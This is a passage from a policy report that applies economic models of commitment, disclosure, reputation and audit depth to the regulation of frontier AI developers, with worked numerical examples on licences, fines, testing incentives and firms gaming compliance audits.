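| Type and incidents; binding rule to renew only good developers with a clean record | Yes | 0.60 | 0.445 |
| Type and care; binding fine above 15 for lack of care | Yes | 0.60 | 0.45 |

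The last two rows show that the harm comes from the lack of commitment, not from the information itself. If the deep audit also reveals whether developers took care, a binding fine of more than 15 for those that did not is enough to make developers take care. The regulator can then use what it knows about a developer's type only to decide on renewal, and the deep audit beats the shallow one outright.

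A binding renewal rule would do almost as well. Under the rule in the third row, the regulator sometimes has to close a good developer that took care but was unlucky. This happens to only one developer in twenty, so it lowers the chance of a clean second period by 0.005. But in each such case, the regulator must replace a developer that has a 0.50 chance of a clean period with one that has a 0.40 chance, when the care it wanted to encourage has already been taken. The regulator will therefore renew the licence unless something binds it to the rule.

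An audit that only sometimes reveals a developer's type weakens the incentive to take care by less. In the same example, if the audit reveals the type a fifth of the time and the regulator otherwise goes by incidents, taking care still gains a developer 20 × 0.8 = 16, so developers do it. If the audit reveals the type more than a quarter of the time, the gain drops below 15 and developers stop taking care. At 30 per cent, the chance of a clean first period is back to 0.40, and the second-period chance is about 0.42, even lower than with the shallow audit. Without care, good developers have more incidents and look more like bad ones, so a regulator who does not learn the type from the audit also learns less from the record. A moderately deeper audit could therefore worsen both incentives and screening.

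### Renegotiated terms and rising standards

In Crémer's model, the principal alone decides not to carry out a threat, whereas Dewatripont and Maskin studied contract terms that both sides later want to change. They point out that observing more can leave the parties with a worse contract, but only if they cannot commit to never renegotiating.

In their model, an owner hires a manager for a task. The manager can save himself effort by first buying equipment and then hiring staff, and only he finds out how easily he can delegate the work. The contract insures him by giving him a bigger budget if delegation turns out to be hard, which tempts a manager with an easy task to claim that his is hard. To deter this lie, the contract makes anyone who claims a hard task hire fewer staff than would be efficient. This limit hurts a manager with an easy task more, because he could have made better use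 of the staff.

If the owner can see the equipment purchases, she infers from a small purchase that the task is hard. She and the manager then both gain by lifting the limit on staff. But they would also lift it if the manager had lied and bought little equipment, so the limit no longer deters lying. Dewatripont and Maskin proved that the owner can do better by watching only the staff, if delegation is uncertain enough and staff are cheap compared with equipment.

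A regulator might do something similar when a developer claims that its model is unusually hard to make safe. It could give the developer extra time to meet a standard if the developer limits the model to a few customers, a condition that a developer with no real difficulty would reject. If an early audit then finds a slow development plan that fits the claim, the regulator may believe the developer and lift the limit. But a developer with no real difficulty could also draw up a slow plan to get the limit lifted. The audit causes this problem only because it examines evidence the developer can tailor to its claim. Tests that directly measured how hard the model was to secure would reveal false claims.

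Dewatripont and Maskin also conjecture that renegotiation becomes more troublesome the longer a contract lasts. A regulator's relationship with a frontier developer may last for decades. Watson, Miller and Olsen, in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation*, describe a case in which repeated renegotiation postpones intense monitoring indefinitely. When monitoring is costly, the best contract in their example sets mild monitoring now and intense monitoring later. The parties agree on the same contract again each period, so intense monitoring happens only if talks break down. A developer and a regulator could similarly agree every year that the thorough audit will start the following year.

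Better information can also make a principal too harsh. Zhu (2019) models an employer who monitors a worker privately and reports what she finds, with the worker's pay and job depending on her reports. Some kinds of extra information would let her extract a lot of effort in a very inefficient way. She would like to promise at the start not to do this, but the promise is not believable because nobody can check her reports.

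The ratchet effect is the best-known problem of this sort. An agent that reveals how much it can do will face tougher demands later, so it has a reason to do less now. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed the effect for a planner setting a firm's targets. In Laffont and Tirole's *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988), a principal sees the agent's costs or profits in the first period and then revises the terms for the second. Only the agent knows its ability, and good performance could come from either ability or effort.

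Suppose an AI developer could spend $2 million a year to reduce successful attacks on its safety filter from five in a thousand to one in a thousand, and that this would bring in $5 million of extra business in the first year. If the legal standard stays at five in a thousand, the improvement is profitable. But if the regulator responds by requiring every developer to reach one in a thousand for the next three years, the developer spends $8 million over four years and loses its advantage over rivals after the first, so it will not improve the filter.

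A deeper audit has a mixed effect on this problem. If the auditor can see that the company already has a better filter, the company gains nothing by hiding it and may as well use it. But the company then has less reason to develop one in the first place. Dewatripont and Maskin cite a model by Riordan in which a government may choose not to observe a defence firm's production costs, because the information would change the contract it offered and so discourage the firm from investing beforehand. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, finds that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentives to reveal what it privately knows. A regulator that promises to keep a standard for several years would protect the reward for improving, but it would have to tolerate a standard that it knows is too lax.

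### Care as a way to build a reputation

A developer may take care even if it has no licence to lose, because it wants customers, investors and officials to think it is safe. In models of reputation, an agent works hard to make observers believe that it is able. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) summarises two findings about how information affects this motive. Holmstrom noted that more precise information about ability weakens the motive, since the agent has less to prove. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) gave examples in which an agent works harder when the principal receives only a coarse signal of its performance.

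A simple version of the usual model separates two kinds of audit. Suppose a developer's safety record is the sum of its type, its care and its luck, and that type and luck follow bell curves. Observers use the record to estimate the type. If they also have an audit that measures the type directly but with some error, the weight they give to the record is

record's precision ÷ (precision of their prior belief + audit's precision + record's precision),

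where a signal is more precise if chance affects it less. Care improves the record, so the reward for care is proportional to this weight. With no audit, and a precision of 1 for both the record and the prior belief, the weight is 1/2. An audit of type with a precision of 2 reduces it to 1/4. If auditors instead improve the record itself, for example by finding incidents that the company missed, and raise its precision from 1 to 3, the weight goes up to 3/4. Two equally deep audits can therefore push care in opposite directions.

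Rodina shows that a more complete record of performance may not maximise effort, even when more effort leads to better results and better results suggest higher ability. Rodina can show that it does by also assuming that effort makes results more informative about ability. The licence example meets this condition, because care widens the gap between good and bad developers from 0.5 against 0.3 to 0.9 against 0.3. Some safety measures might have the opposite effect. If every developer that bought the same filter had an equally clean record, the record would reveal little about which developers were sound, and buying the filter would do little for a developer's reputation.

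A sharp pass mark can also make a less informative audit more effective. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, find that an agent whose pay drops steeply if it is seen to shirk more than a certain amount may shirk more when the principal knows more. Suppose a developer must complete 80 per cent of a very long list of tests. If the auditor checks the whole list, the developer can stop at exactly 80 per cent. If the auditor checks ten tests at random and fails any developer with more than two missing, a developer that stops at 80 per cent fails about 32 per cent of the time. Completing 90 per cent reduces this to about 7 per cent, which may be worth the extra work. A penalty that grew with each missing test would remove the developer's reason to stop at the pass mark, so the regulator could check the whole list without weakening the incentive to do more.

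### Auditing decisions rather than results

Prat's own argument concerns the quality of judgement. His agent is an expert who receives a private clue about the state of the world, makes a decision, and wants to look competent. The principal sees either the outcome alone or both the outcome and the decision. Prat finds that when the principal sees the decision too, the expert may ignore the clue and do whatever a competent expert would be expected to do.

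His numerical example fits a safety team that must decide whether a new model is dangerous. In it, half of models are dangerous and half of teams are able. An able team always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one, while a weak team guesses about both. If outsiders learn only whether the team was right, the team does best by following its own evidence and is right 5/8 of the time.

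If outsiders also see what the team decided, calling the model dangerous is safer for the team's reputation. An able team would never call a dangerous model safe, so a team that does so reveals that it is weak. The opposite mistake does no harm to its reputation, because both kinds of team can only guess about safe models. So teams stop reporting honestly. In the outcome that Prat describes, they all give the same answer whatever their evidence shows, are right only half the time, and reveal nothing about their ability. If able teams were instead better at recognising safe models, concern for reputation would push teams towards declaring every model safe.

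This is worse than the problem in Crémer's model, where extra information weakens incentives but still improves screening. In Prat's model, it can damage both when one decision would look much more impressive than the other. Otherwise, seeing decisions helps screening without changing behaviour. Prat notes that the principal has the most to gain from looking at a decision afterwards in exactly the cases where it should have committed not to look.

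He also finds that a principal who sees results more often can safely see more decisions, because the fear of being wrong deters experts from playing to the audience. This is discouraging for AI safety, because regulators will see many small incidents but, with luck, no catastrophes, so they will rarely find out whether a decision about catastrophic risk was right. Fox and Van Weelden add in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also hurt if one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other. For example, if a model has a 10 per cent chance of being very dangerous, a team that wants only to be right will approve it, although a regulator might much prefer to wait.

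Prat's argument applies to judgements, not to routine checks. An auditor who asks whether the company ran the tests in its safety plan is checking how careful the company was, and it does not matter if every company does the same thing. The risk arises when the auditor reads the discussion in which staff weighed ambiguous results. Prat cites the US Supreme Court's 1974 ruling on President Nixon's tapes, in which the Court reasoned that people speak less candidly if they expect the public to read their remarks. That is a stronger argument against publication than against confidential disclosure to a regulator. Prat also reports that Sweden withholds documents about a public decision until officials have carried it out. Auditors could similarly wait to read internal debates until some months after a release, when there is at least some evidence of how the model behaved.

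### How well the models fit frontier developers

Crémer's argument assumes that the shallow audit was producing care. In the licence example, incidents are so common that care makes a large difference to the developer's chance of renewal. Catastrophes are much rarer. If every chance of an incident in the example were a hundred times smaller, care would lower the average developer's chance of an incident by only 0.002. With a licence worth 100, care would then be worth 0.2 to the developer but cost 15. Developers would not take care under the shallow audit either, so the regulator would lose nothing by learning their types. Crémer's warning therefore applies more to frequent, minor failures, such as leaks of customer data, than to the extreme risks that the American laws address.

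He also assumes that a replacement is available. But a regulator of frontier AI oversees only a handful of companies, and closing one could disrupt millions of users and many businesses. In the example, replacing a developer after an incident under the shallow audit raises the chance of a clean second period by 0.075. Suppose the regulator considers the disruption from closing a developer as bad as a 0.09 higher chance of an incident. It would then renew the licence even after an incident, and developers, knowing this, would not take care. With a deep audit, it could identify a bad developer, whose replacement raises the chance of a clean second period by 0.10, and would be willing to close it. In this case, the deeper audit makes the threat of closure more believable, though only against bad developers. If the regulator considered the disruption worse than a 0.10 higher chance of an incident,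 it would close nobody, and only fines or other conditions could make the audit useful.

No American law in force requires a frontier developer to renew a licence. The EU's power to withdraw a model and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act come closest. Officials could choose not to use either, so Crémer's problem fits both well. An official who knows that a company is generally sound will hesitate to halt its main product over one bad incident.

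Type and care are easier to separate in the models than in an audit. A developer's type may also change when it adopts a new training method, so last year's finding that it was sound may no longer justify leniency. This makes the regulator's threat more believable, because a new incident again provides information about the developer's type, but it reduces what the regulator gains from screening.

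The ratchet effect seems to fit frontier AI better than Crémer's model does. There are few developers, they release new models often, and regulators will see what the best developers can achieve. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise minimum requirements for safety plans over time, and they would probably take the best current practice into account. A developer might still improve its safeguards to win customers or avoid lawsuits, but it would have less reason to show officials that stricter rules are feasible.

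### What could make a regulator's threats believable

Statutory penalties are the most direct answer. A fine is a more credible threat than closure because the regulator can collect it without losing a sound developer. The fine has to depend on care, though, and be larger if auditors often miss a lack of care.

A law that permits but does not require a fine only partly solves the problem, because a prosecutor can still be lenient with a company that seems sound. Legislators could make the fine automatic once an auditor certifies a serious breach. That would bind officials, but it would hand the decision to an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays, so the auditor's independence would matter more.

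Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, examines which promises a regulator most needs to keep. In the model, a firm knows the strictest standard it can bear and will leave if the regulator sets a stricter one. The regulator cannot use fines, but it can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's limit. With full commitment, it inspects some firms at random and rewards those that told the truth with a laxer standard than it would choose after learning their limits. Without commitment, firms do not believe they will get that reward, because the regulator would rather tighten the standard once it knows what they can bear. This is close to the ratchet effect.

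Ahmadzadeh then compares a regulator that can commit only to standards with one that can commit only to inspections. The first does at least as well. It can announce that if it skips a required inspection, the firm will face a standard so strict that the firm would leave. Skipping the inspection would then gain the regulator nothing, so it inspects. A regulator that can commit only to inspections may have to inspect some firms that it would rather turn away. This gives some support to fixing standards in law and leaving the timing of audits to officials. Illinois has done nearly the opposite by fixing a yearly audit and letting developers write much of their own standard. But Ahmadzadeh's model has no fines and no hidden care, so it is weak evidence about a law that relies on both.

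Legislators could also withhold some information from the people who decide penalties. Cowen and Glazer note that giving monitoring decisions to a poorly informed principal can make sense. An auditor might tell an enforcement office only whether an incident occurred and whether the developer followed its safety plan, and send evidence about the developer's type to a different office that sets conditions for future models. The enforcement office could not excuse a developer for being sound, because it would not know whether the developer was sound. If one agency did both jobs, it could at least decide the penalty before looking at the evidence on type.

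Deliberately keeping officials ignorant is hard. Dewatripont and Maskin think that a party can credibly limit what it observes if monitoring requires preparation, since it cannot collect the information later. But AI developers keep model weights, test results and messages, so a regulator with investigative powers can usually obtain them later. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could request an IVO's full report and its evidence at any time. A legal barrier between offices would need an exception for imminent danger, and officials might use that exception whenever they were curious about a case.

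Who makes the decision also matters. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight*, by Gerardi, Monzon and Grillo, studies politicians whose proposals need an outside authority's approval. When a politician is easy to motivate, an authority that favours a reform can make the reform less likely to be approved, because the politician may work less on it for a friendly judge. An office responsible for promoting the AI industry might have the same effect on developers' safety work. *Regulatory Monitors*, a law review article on how American agencies police companies, treats an agency's monitors and lawyers as rivals who review each other's work, so some separation may be possible within one agency.

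A regulator might also keep its word to protect its reputation, which is the reason Holmstrom gives for firms honouring unwritten promises to their workers. In the licence example, closing a good developer after an incident lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.10 in the next period. If being lenient once would convince all future developers that the threat is empty, the regulator loses about 0.20 for each new developer that then stops taking care. A regulator that expects to oversee even one more new developer should therefore carry out the threat, unless it cares less than half as much about that developer's incidents as about the present one's.

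Ahmadzadeh suggests that reputation works best when a regulator deals with many firms, either at once or in turn. A regulator of frontier AI oversees few firms and, for serious incidents, has few occasions to show that it will carry out its threats. Its leaders also change with elections. An official who plans to leave within the year can spare a sound developer and take credit for avoiding the disruption, leaving a successor to deal with developers who no longer believe the threat.

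## Theory: why developers who must report may investigate less

In Crémer's and Prat's models, the principal chooses how closely to look at facts that already exist. But much of the information a safety regulator wants does not exist until the developer produces it. For example, nobody knows whether a new AI model can help an amateur make a biological weapon until someone tests it, and the developer usually decides whether to pay for the test. A developer that must report whatever it finds may therefore prefer to investigate less.

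Economists have studied this deliberate ignorance mostly through sellers who can test a product before selling it. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that a seller will test and disclose the results when disclosure is voluntary, but may not test when the law makes disclosure mandatory.

### How a duty to disclose can stop testing

Suppose a model is worth 100 to customers if it is safe and 20 if it is dangerous. A quarter of models are dangerous, and a perfectly accurate test costs 5. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

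If the law requires developers to disclose any results they have, a developer that discloses nothing must not have tested. Customers value its untested model at the average, 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. A developer that tests will sell its model for 100 three times out of four and for 20 otherwise. That also averages 80, but the test costs 5, which leaves 75, so no developer tests.

Now suppose developers may keep their results secret. If customers still paid 80 for a model without results, a developer could test secretly, sell for 100 after a good result, and hide a bad one and sell for 80. It would make 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 − 5 = 90 on average. Every developer would do this, so customers would soon take silence as bad news and offer only 20. A developer that doesn't test would then make 20, while one that does would make 75 on average, so everyone tests. Developers end up 5 worse off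 than under mandatory disclosure. An industry may therefore support a disclosure duty because it will reveal little.

Even under mandatory disclosure, a developer may choose to test if it can repair the problems it finds. If it can make a dangerous model safe for 10, testing earns it 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 90 − 5 = 92.5, more than the 80 it earns without testing. In this example, testing is worthwhile whenever the repair costs less than 60. A disclosure duty is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from looking for a bug it can fix in an afternoon. It might stop one from testing whether its training method produces deceptive models, because fixing that could require retraining the model.

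Audit depth matters because a duty to disclose works only if someone can discover a concealed result. An auditor who only queries the model would probably never learn of a bad internal test, so developers could treat disclosure as voluntary even if the law requires it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that a right to stay silent is worthless if the other side can ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. An auditor who can interview the safety team will ask that question. A deeper audit therefore makes disclosure mandatory in practice, which may reduce testing.

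### Whether the missing tests matter

In the example without repairs, society loses nothing when developers stop testing, because the model goes on sale either way and the test only changes the price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, calls this kind of information "mere foreknowledge" and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of what is for sale. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that sellers should have a duty to disclose. The duty does not stop sellers from looking for faults worth repairing, because they still gain from the repair through a higher price.

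That is a good argument for mandatory disclosure in an ordinary sale, but it is weaker when the product can hurt people who never bought it, such as a model that helps someone release a virus. Suppose a dangerous model also does 200 of damage to outsiders, and repairing it costs 70. Under mandatory disclosure, developers do not test, because the repair costs more than 60. They earn 80 per model and outsiders lose 50 on average, which leaves society with 30. Under voluntary disclosure, all developers test and repair any dangerous model they find, because they keep 30 after the repair and would get only 20 by staying silent. They earn 77.5 on average and outsiders lose nothing, so mandatory disclosure leaves society 47.5 worse off per model.

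### When silence may be innocent

Customers in these examples can interpret a developer's silence because every developer can test at a cost of 5. Some dangers from AI have no reliable test, so a developer may be silent because it has no results to report. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) allows for this by giving each firm its own cost of learning how harmful its product is. Customers don't see that cost or whether the firm paid it.

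Let *h* be the expected harm from a product, and π(*h*) the firm's profit when customers know *h*. If the firm must disclose, learning *h* is worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]),

which is positive because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. If the firm may keep quiet, let *s* be the harm customers expect from a silent firm's product. The firm reveals *h* only when it is below *s*, so learning it is worth

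E[max(π(*h*), π(*s*))] − π(*s*).

Polinsky and Shavell show that firms always investigate more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that gets bad news can hide it, and a firm that never investigated earns less because customers suspect it of hiding something. But customers also buy some products they would have avoided had they known the risk, so total welfare can be higher or lower than under mandatory disclosure. The paper gives no simple condition for telling which rule is better.

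A change to the earlier example shows how secrecy can backfire. Suppose half of developers can still test for 5, but testing would cost the other half 50, so they never test. Out of every eight developers, four have not tested and one has found a danger. If that one keeps quiet, customers will pay (4 × 80 + 20) ÷ 5 = 68 for a model without results. Hiding a danger now brings in 68 instead of 20.

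| Cost of repair | If developers must disclose | If developers may keep results secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Those with cheap tests test and repair | Those with cheap tests test and repair |
| 40 | Those with cheap tests test and repair | Those with cheap tests test, but hide dangers |
| 70 | Nobody tests | Those with cheap tests test, but hide dangers |

When the repair costs 40, a developer keeps 60 by repairing the danger and 68 by hiding it, so mandatory disclosure is clearly better. When the repair costs 70, the danger goes unrepaired under either rule, but if developers may keep their findings secret, the evidence at least exists and a whistleblower could reveal it. So voluntary disclosure does the most good when testing is cheap for every developer and outsiders know it.

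Developers may also suspect what a test will find before they run it. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, has reason to suspect water under the foundations. If she must disclose a surveyor's report, she may decide not to hire a surveyor and sell at the price of an average house. Owners of sounder houses may then pay for an otherwise pointless survey to set themselves apart from her.

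A numerical example shows how this could happen with AI models. Suppose half of developers think their model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the rest think theirs has a 45 per cent chance. A test now costs 20 and a repair 10. For a model with a 45 per cent risk, testing brings an expected benefit of 0.45 × (80 − 10) = 31.5, which is more than the test costs. But if no developer tests, the developer of this model can sell it untested for 80, while testing would leave the developer with 75.5. Developers of the safer models would get 79.5 by testing, also less than 80, so they don't test either. If customers instead assumed that every untested model came from the riskier half, they would pay only 64 for it, and all developers would test.

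This is a problem for screening, since the developers with the most to hide may have the fewest records. But if a developer has skipped a test that similar companies run, a regulator can reasonably treat its model as riskier than average until someone runs the test.

Bar-Gill and Porat also consider requiring disclosure only after the sale. Sellers would then have more reason to investigate than if they had to disclose beforehand, but less than if they never had to disclose. A regulator could ask for some test results only after a model's release. That may be acceptable for research on minor faults, but millions of users might by then have access to a model with a catastrophic danger.

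### Requiring the test

A simpler answer is to make testing compulsory as well. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but they doubt that it can, citing how narrow existing testing duties are. American bicycle makers must test that the brakes work for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and they need not test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

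A law could similarly require developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. One developer might give the job to two engineers for an afternoon, while another might hire virologists for a month and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. Both could report that they found nothing. The Illinois Act would let a developer write the easier test into its safety plan.

Suppose the law requires a test and the disclosure of its result, and a repair costs 10. A thorough test costs 5 and finds every danger, while a superficial one costs 1 and finds a tenth of them. If customers trust a pass and pay 100 for it, a developer earns 92.5 by testing thoroughly and 98.75 by testing superficially. The cheap repair that made testing worthwhile before is no longer enough to make thorough testing worthwhile, because a developer can now sell a dangerous model as safe without knowing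 it. Customers may eventually realise this and pay only about 82 for a pass, but a thorough developer that cannot prove its thoroughness would still earn slightly less than a superficial one.

An auditor who can tell thorough testing from superficial testing would solve the problem. Customers could then pay 100 when the developer passes a thorough test and 82 when it passes a superficial one, so the developer would earn 92.5 by testing thoroughly and about 81 by testing superficially. The auditor would need to know who did the testing, how long they spent, what they tried and which lines of inquiry they dropped. Much of this is the outside-the-box information that Casper and colleagues describe. Repeating a sample of the tests would also help, since testing logs can be falsified.

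Regulators also need to choose how hard the test is to pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies sellers who choose their own test and may withhold the result. Most sellers in such a market are likely to use simple pass/fail tests, and a planner could make the market more informative and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that designs its own danger test may therefore report only that its model passed, when a regulator needs to know how close the model came to failing.

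### Penalties for problems a developer finds itself

In the 1990s, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors told the state, which used the review to seek more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, write that the state would never have known of the violations without the review. The case gave other companies a reason not to conduct similar reviews.

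Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, does not necessarily solve this. Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because customers expect compensation and so ignore the risk. Shavell's earlier *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) models the incentive to investigate. As Pfaff and Sanchirico describe that model, strict liability works well, but investigating does not make a firm more likely to face a lawsuit or a fine, whereas it did for Coors.

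In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm may have a fault that it cannot repair until it pays to investigate, and the investigation leaves evidence that makes the regulator more likely to find the fault too. Suppose a developer's fault would do $10 million of harm and cost $6 million to repair. The regulator will discover it half the time if the developer has investigated, and a fifth of the time if it has not. A fine of $20 million gives a developer that knows about the fault the right incentive, because leaving it alone costs an expected $10 million and repairing it costs $6 million. But a developer that never investigates expects to pay only 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, so it is better off not investigating, even if the investigation is free.

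Pfaff and Sanchirico would raise the fine for firms that did not investigate. If that fine is $50 million, not looking also costs the developer an expected $10 million, so it will look for the fault if the search costs less than $4 million. The regulator must know whether the developer looked, which again requires an audit of the testing process. If the regulator cannot tell, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on how the regulator discovered the violation, whether the firm reported it, or what the firm did to correct it.

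The example also shows that different kinds of audit access can have opposite effects on a developer's incentive to investigate. An auditor who reads the developer's files but runs no tests will mostly find faults the developer has already found, which makes investigating riskier for the developer. Independent tests may also reveal faults the developer hasn't found. If they raised the chance of discovering an uninvestigated fault from a fifth to a half, the expected cost of not investigating would be $10 million, even with the same fine. A regulator that wants access to internal test results should therefore also have its auditors run some tests of their own.

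Regulators have more often offered leniency. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 policy waived the part of a fine that reflects a violation's gravity if a firm found the violation through a systematic audit, reported it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Repeated violations and those that might cause serious harm did not qualify. Aviation authorities protect some safety reports for similar reasons. By 2000, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, 21 American states had gone further than the agency by making companies' self-audits privileged. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) explains that such a privilege prevents the other side from obtaining the documents and keeps them from being used in court.

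Leniency works best when a repair is cheap and the fine is for a past failure that no repair can undo. Suppose a careless developer's safety filter has been failing for months. Finding out why costs $1 million, and repairing the filter costs another $1 million. The fine is $20 million, and the chances of discovery are the same as before.

| Fine | Expected cost if the developer looks | Expected cost if it does not | Most it would pay to prevent the failure |
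|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million in every case | $12 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Nothing if it reports and repairs; otherwise $20 million | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $1.9 million if it reports and repairs; otherwise $20 million | $3.9 million | $4 million | $3.9 million |
| $3 million if it reports and repairs; otherwise $30 million | $5 million | $6 million | $5 million |

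Without leniency, the developer does not investigate. A full waiver persuades it to investigate but also halves what it spends on preventing the failure. Pfaff and Sanchirico report that the legal scholar Dana made this objection to immunity in 1996 and wanted higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. Guerrero and Innes studied state audit laws and found that limited protection and sweeping immunity had opposite effects on pollution.

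The objection is much weaker against a partial discount, as the third row shows. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), studied people who can report their own violations. If someone who stays quiet faces a 20 per cent chance of a $20 million fine, a regulator can fine someone who confesses slightly less than $4 million. The violation costs almost as much as before, so the incentive to avoid it barely changes. The regulator saves the expense of investigating people who confess, and those people avoid the risk of a much larger fine. But Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that people in this model already know what they did wrong. A developer that has to search first needs a larger discount to cover the search, and officials can only guess how large. Developers will stop looking if the discount is too small and take less care if it is too large.

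Leniency also cannot replace inspections. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000) finds that self-policing reduces inspection costs but does not eliminate them, because firms still need to fear discovery. If the regulator's chance of finding an uninvestigated failure fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the expected cost of ignorance to the developer would be $1 million, and even a full waiver would not persuade it to spend $2 million on investigation and repair. A waiver is also worth very little when fines are low. At the Illinois Act's $1 million for a first violation, a 20 per cent chance of discovery has an expected cost of only $200,000.

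The promise of leniency also raises the commitment problem. The Environmental Protection Agency's policy was only a guideline for prosecutors, so a firm that reported its own violation could not be sure of a reduced penalty.

Discounts on fines do not remove the cost of delaying a model. A developer that discovers before release that its model can help design a nerve agent may have broken no rule, and so have no fine to reduce. It may still lose months of sales while it fixes the model. A regulator could prevent that loss by allowing the release anyway, but then it would not be acting on what the test found.

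## Theory: formal models of AI audits

Crémer wrote about workers and Shavell about sellers, so applying their results to AI developers takes some guesswork. Since about 2021, economists and computer scientists have built models of AI regulation specifically. Most of these models treat how much an auditor can see as fixed and analyze how best to use that access. They are therefore more useful for deciding what auditors should examine than how much information they should obtain overall.

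### Asking where interests diverge

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator that oversees a lender whose algorithm predicts which borrowers will default. The lender has data that the regulator lacks and may want to take more risk than the regulator would like. Such a lender would build an algorithm that underestimates defaults among risky applicants so that it can approve them. If many loans later go bad, the regulator cannot tell whether the lender cheated or there was an unexpected recession.

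The auditor in this model cannot take in the whole algorithm, so she sees only a simplified description, such as a formula with a handful of variables that approximates one with hundreds. Most tools for explaining algorithms produce the description that best matches the predictions on average. Blattner and colleagues show that an auditor generally does better by checking for the errors the lender would profit from. Suppose a reckless lender wants borrowers with low credit scores to look less risky than they are, but has no reason to change the average prediction. The auditor then needs only one number, the gap in predicted defaults between borrowers with low and high scores. Checking it can be enough to make the reckless lender build the algorithm the regulator wants. If the lender could profit from more kinds of distortion than the auditor can check, some distortion will remain.

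They also warn against basing penalties only on bad outcomes, because an honest lender might then reject every risky applicant in case a recession makes its loans look reckless.

A frontier developer's interests diverge most from the regulator's when safety work delays a launch. An auditor with only a few weeks would probably learn more from a list of cancelled tests, or of risk thresholds that changed shortly before a release, than from a random sample of documents. But targeting the audit this way works only if the regulator can guess in advance how a developer would cut corners. Blattner and colleagues also assume that failing the audit carries an infinite penalty, whereas Illinois's fine is $1 million.

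### How developers respond to uneven scrutiny

An auditor who concentrates on a few questions also shows the developer what is going unchecked. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who receives statistics on several kinds of harm, such as a system's error rates for different groups of people. A trusted service adds random noise to each statistic to protect the people in the data, a technique known as differential privacy. The auditor divides a fixed total of accuracy and a fixed amount of time for follow-up investigations among the statistics. The developer sees this division before deciding where to direct its own effort.

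The developer wants to reduce the harm that the auditor is likely to notice, as cheaply as possible. Let *η* be the visibility of one kind of harm, from 0 to 1. The developer works on that harm until

*η* × (harm prevented by a little more effort) = (1 + *λ*) × (cost of that effort),

where *λ* is zero unless the developer has used up its safety budget. More visible harms therefore get more effort.

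The paper's worked example has three equally large harms, one of which matters three times as much to society as each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces each harm by 16 per cent. If the auditor concentrates on the most important harm, the developer reduces that harm by 31 per cent and the others by only 5 per cent each. Compared with equal attention, total harm is slightly higher, but harm weighted by importance is 5 per cent lower. An auditor with the right priorities can therefore benefit society by steering the developer's effort towards the harms that matter most.

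An auditor who focuses on whatever is easiest to measure may increase total harm. Burnat and Davidson prove this for a developer that divides its whole safety budget between reducing two equally large harms. If one harm is more visible to the auditor, the developer works more on that harm and less on the other. Total harm is then higher than under an even split, because the extra work on the visible harm has diminishing returns.

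A developer with spare staff can work harder on a newly visible harm without neglecting the others, but one whose safety team is fully occupied has to move people off other work. The Illinois audit centres on documents, so a stretched developer has a reason to spend time on paperwork that it could have spent on testing. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond this way.

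*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates repeated audits of a company that reports a fairness score every six months for six years. The auditor compares some of the reports with the true score and flags any gap too large to be chance. For a score near 50 per cent, the smallest gap the auditor can flag is about 3 percentage points if the report covers 1,000 cases and about 10 points if it covers 100. The table shows how many reports pass before the auditor catches a company that overstates its score by 5 points.

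| What the company does | Auditor checks every third report | The same, but also rejects reports on fewer than 500 cases | Auditor checks every fourth report, then every report after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates every report | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Overstates every report and covers only 100 cases | Never caught | 2 | Never caught |
| Overstates only the reports it knows the auditor will skip | Never caught | Never caught | Never caught |

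An auditor who checked every third report took an average of 2.7 reports to catch a company that made five estimates and reported the best. A company that reported year-old scores lasted 6.4 reports, counting a company that was never caught as lasting 12.

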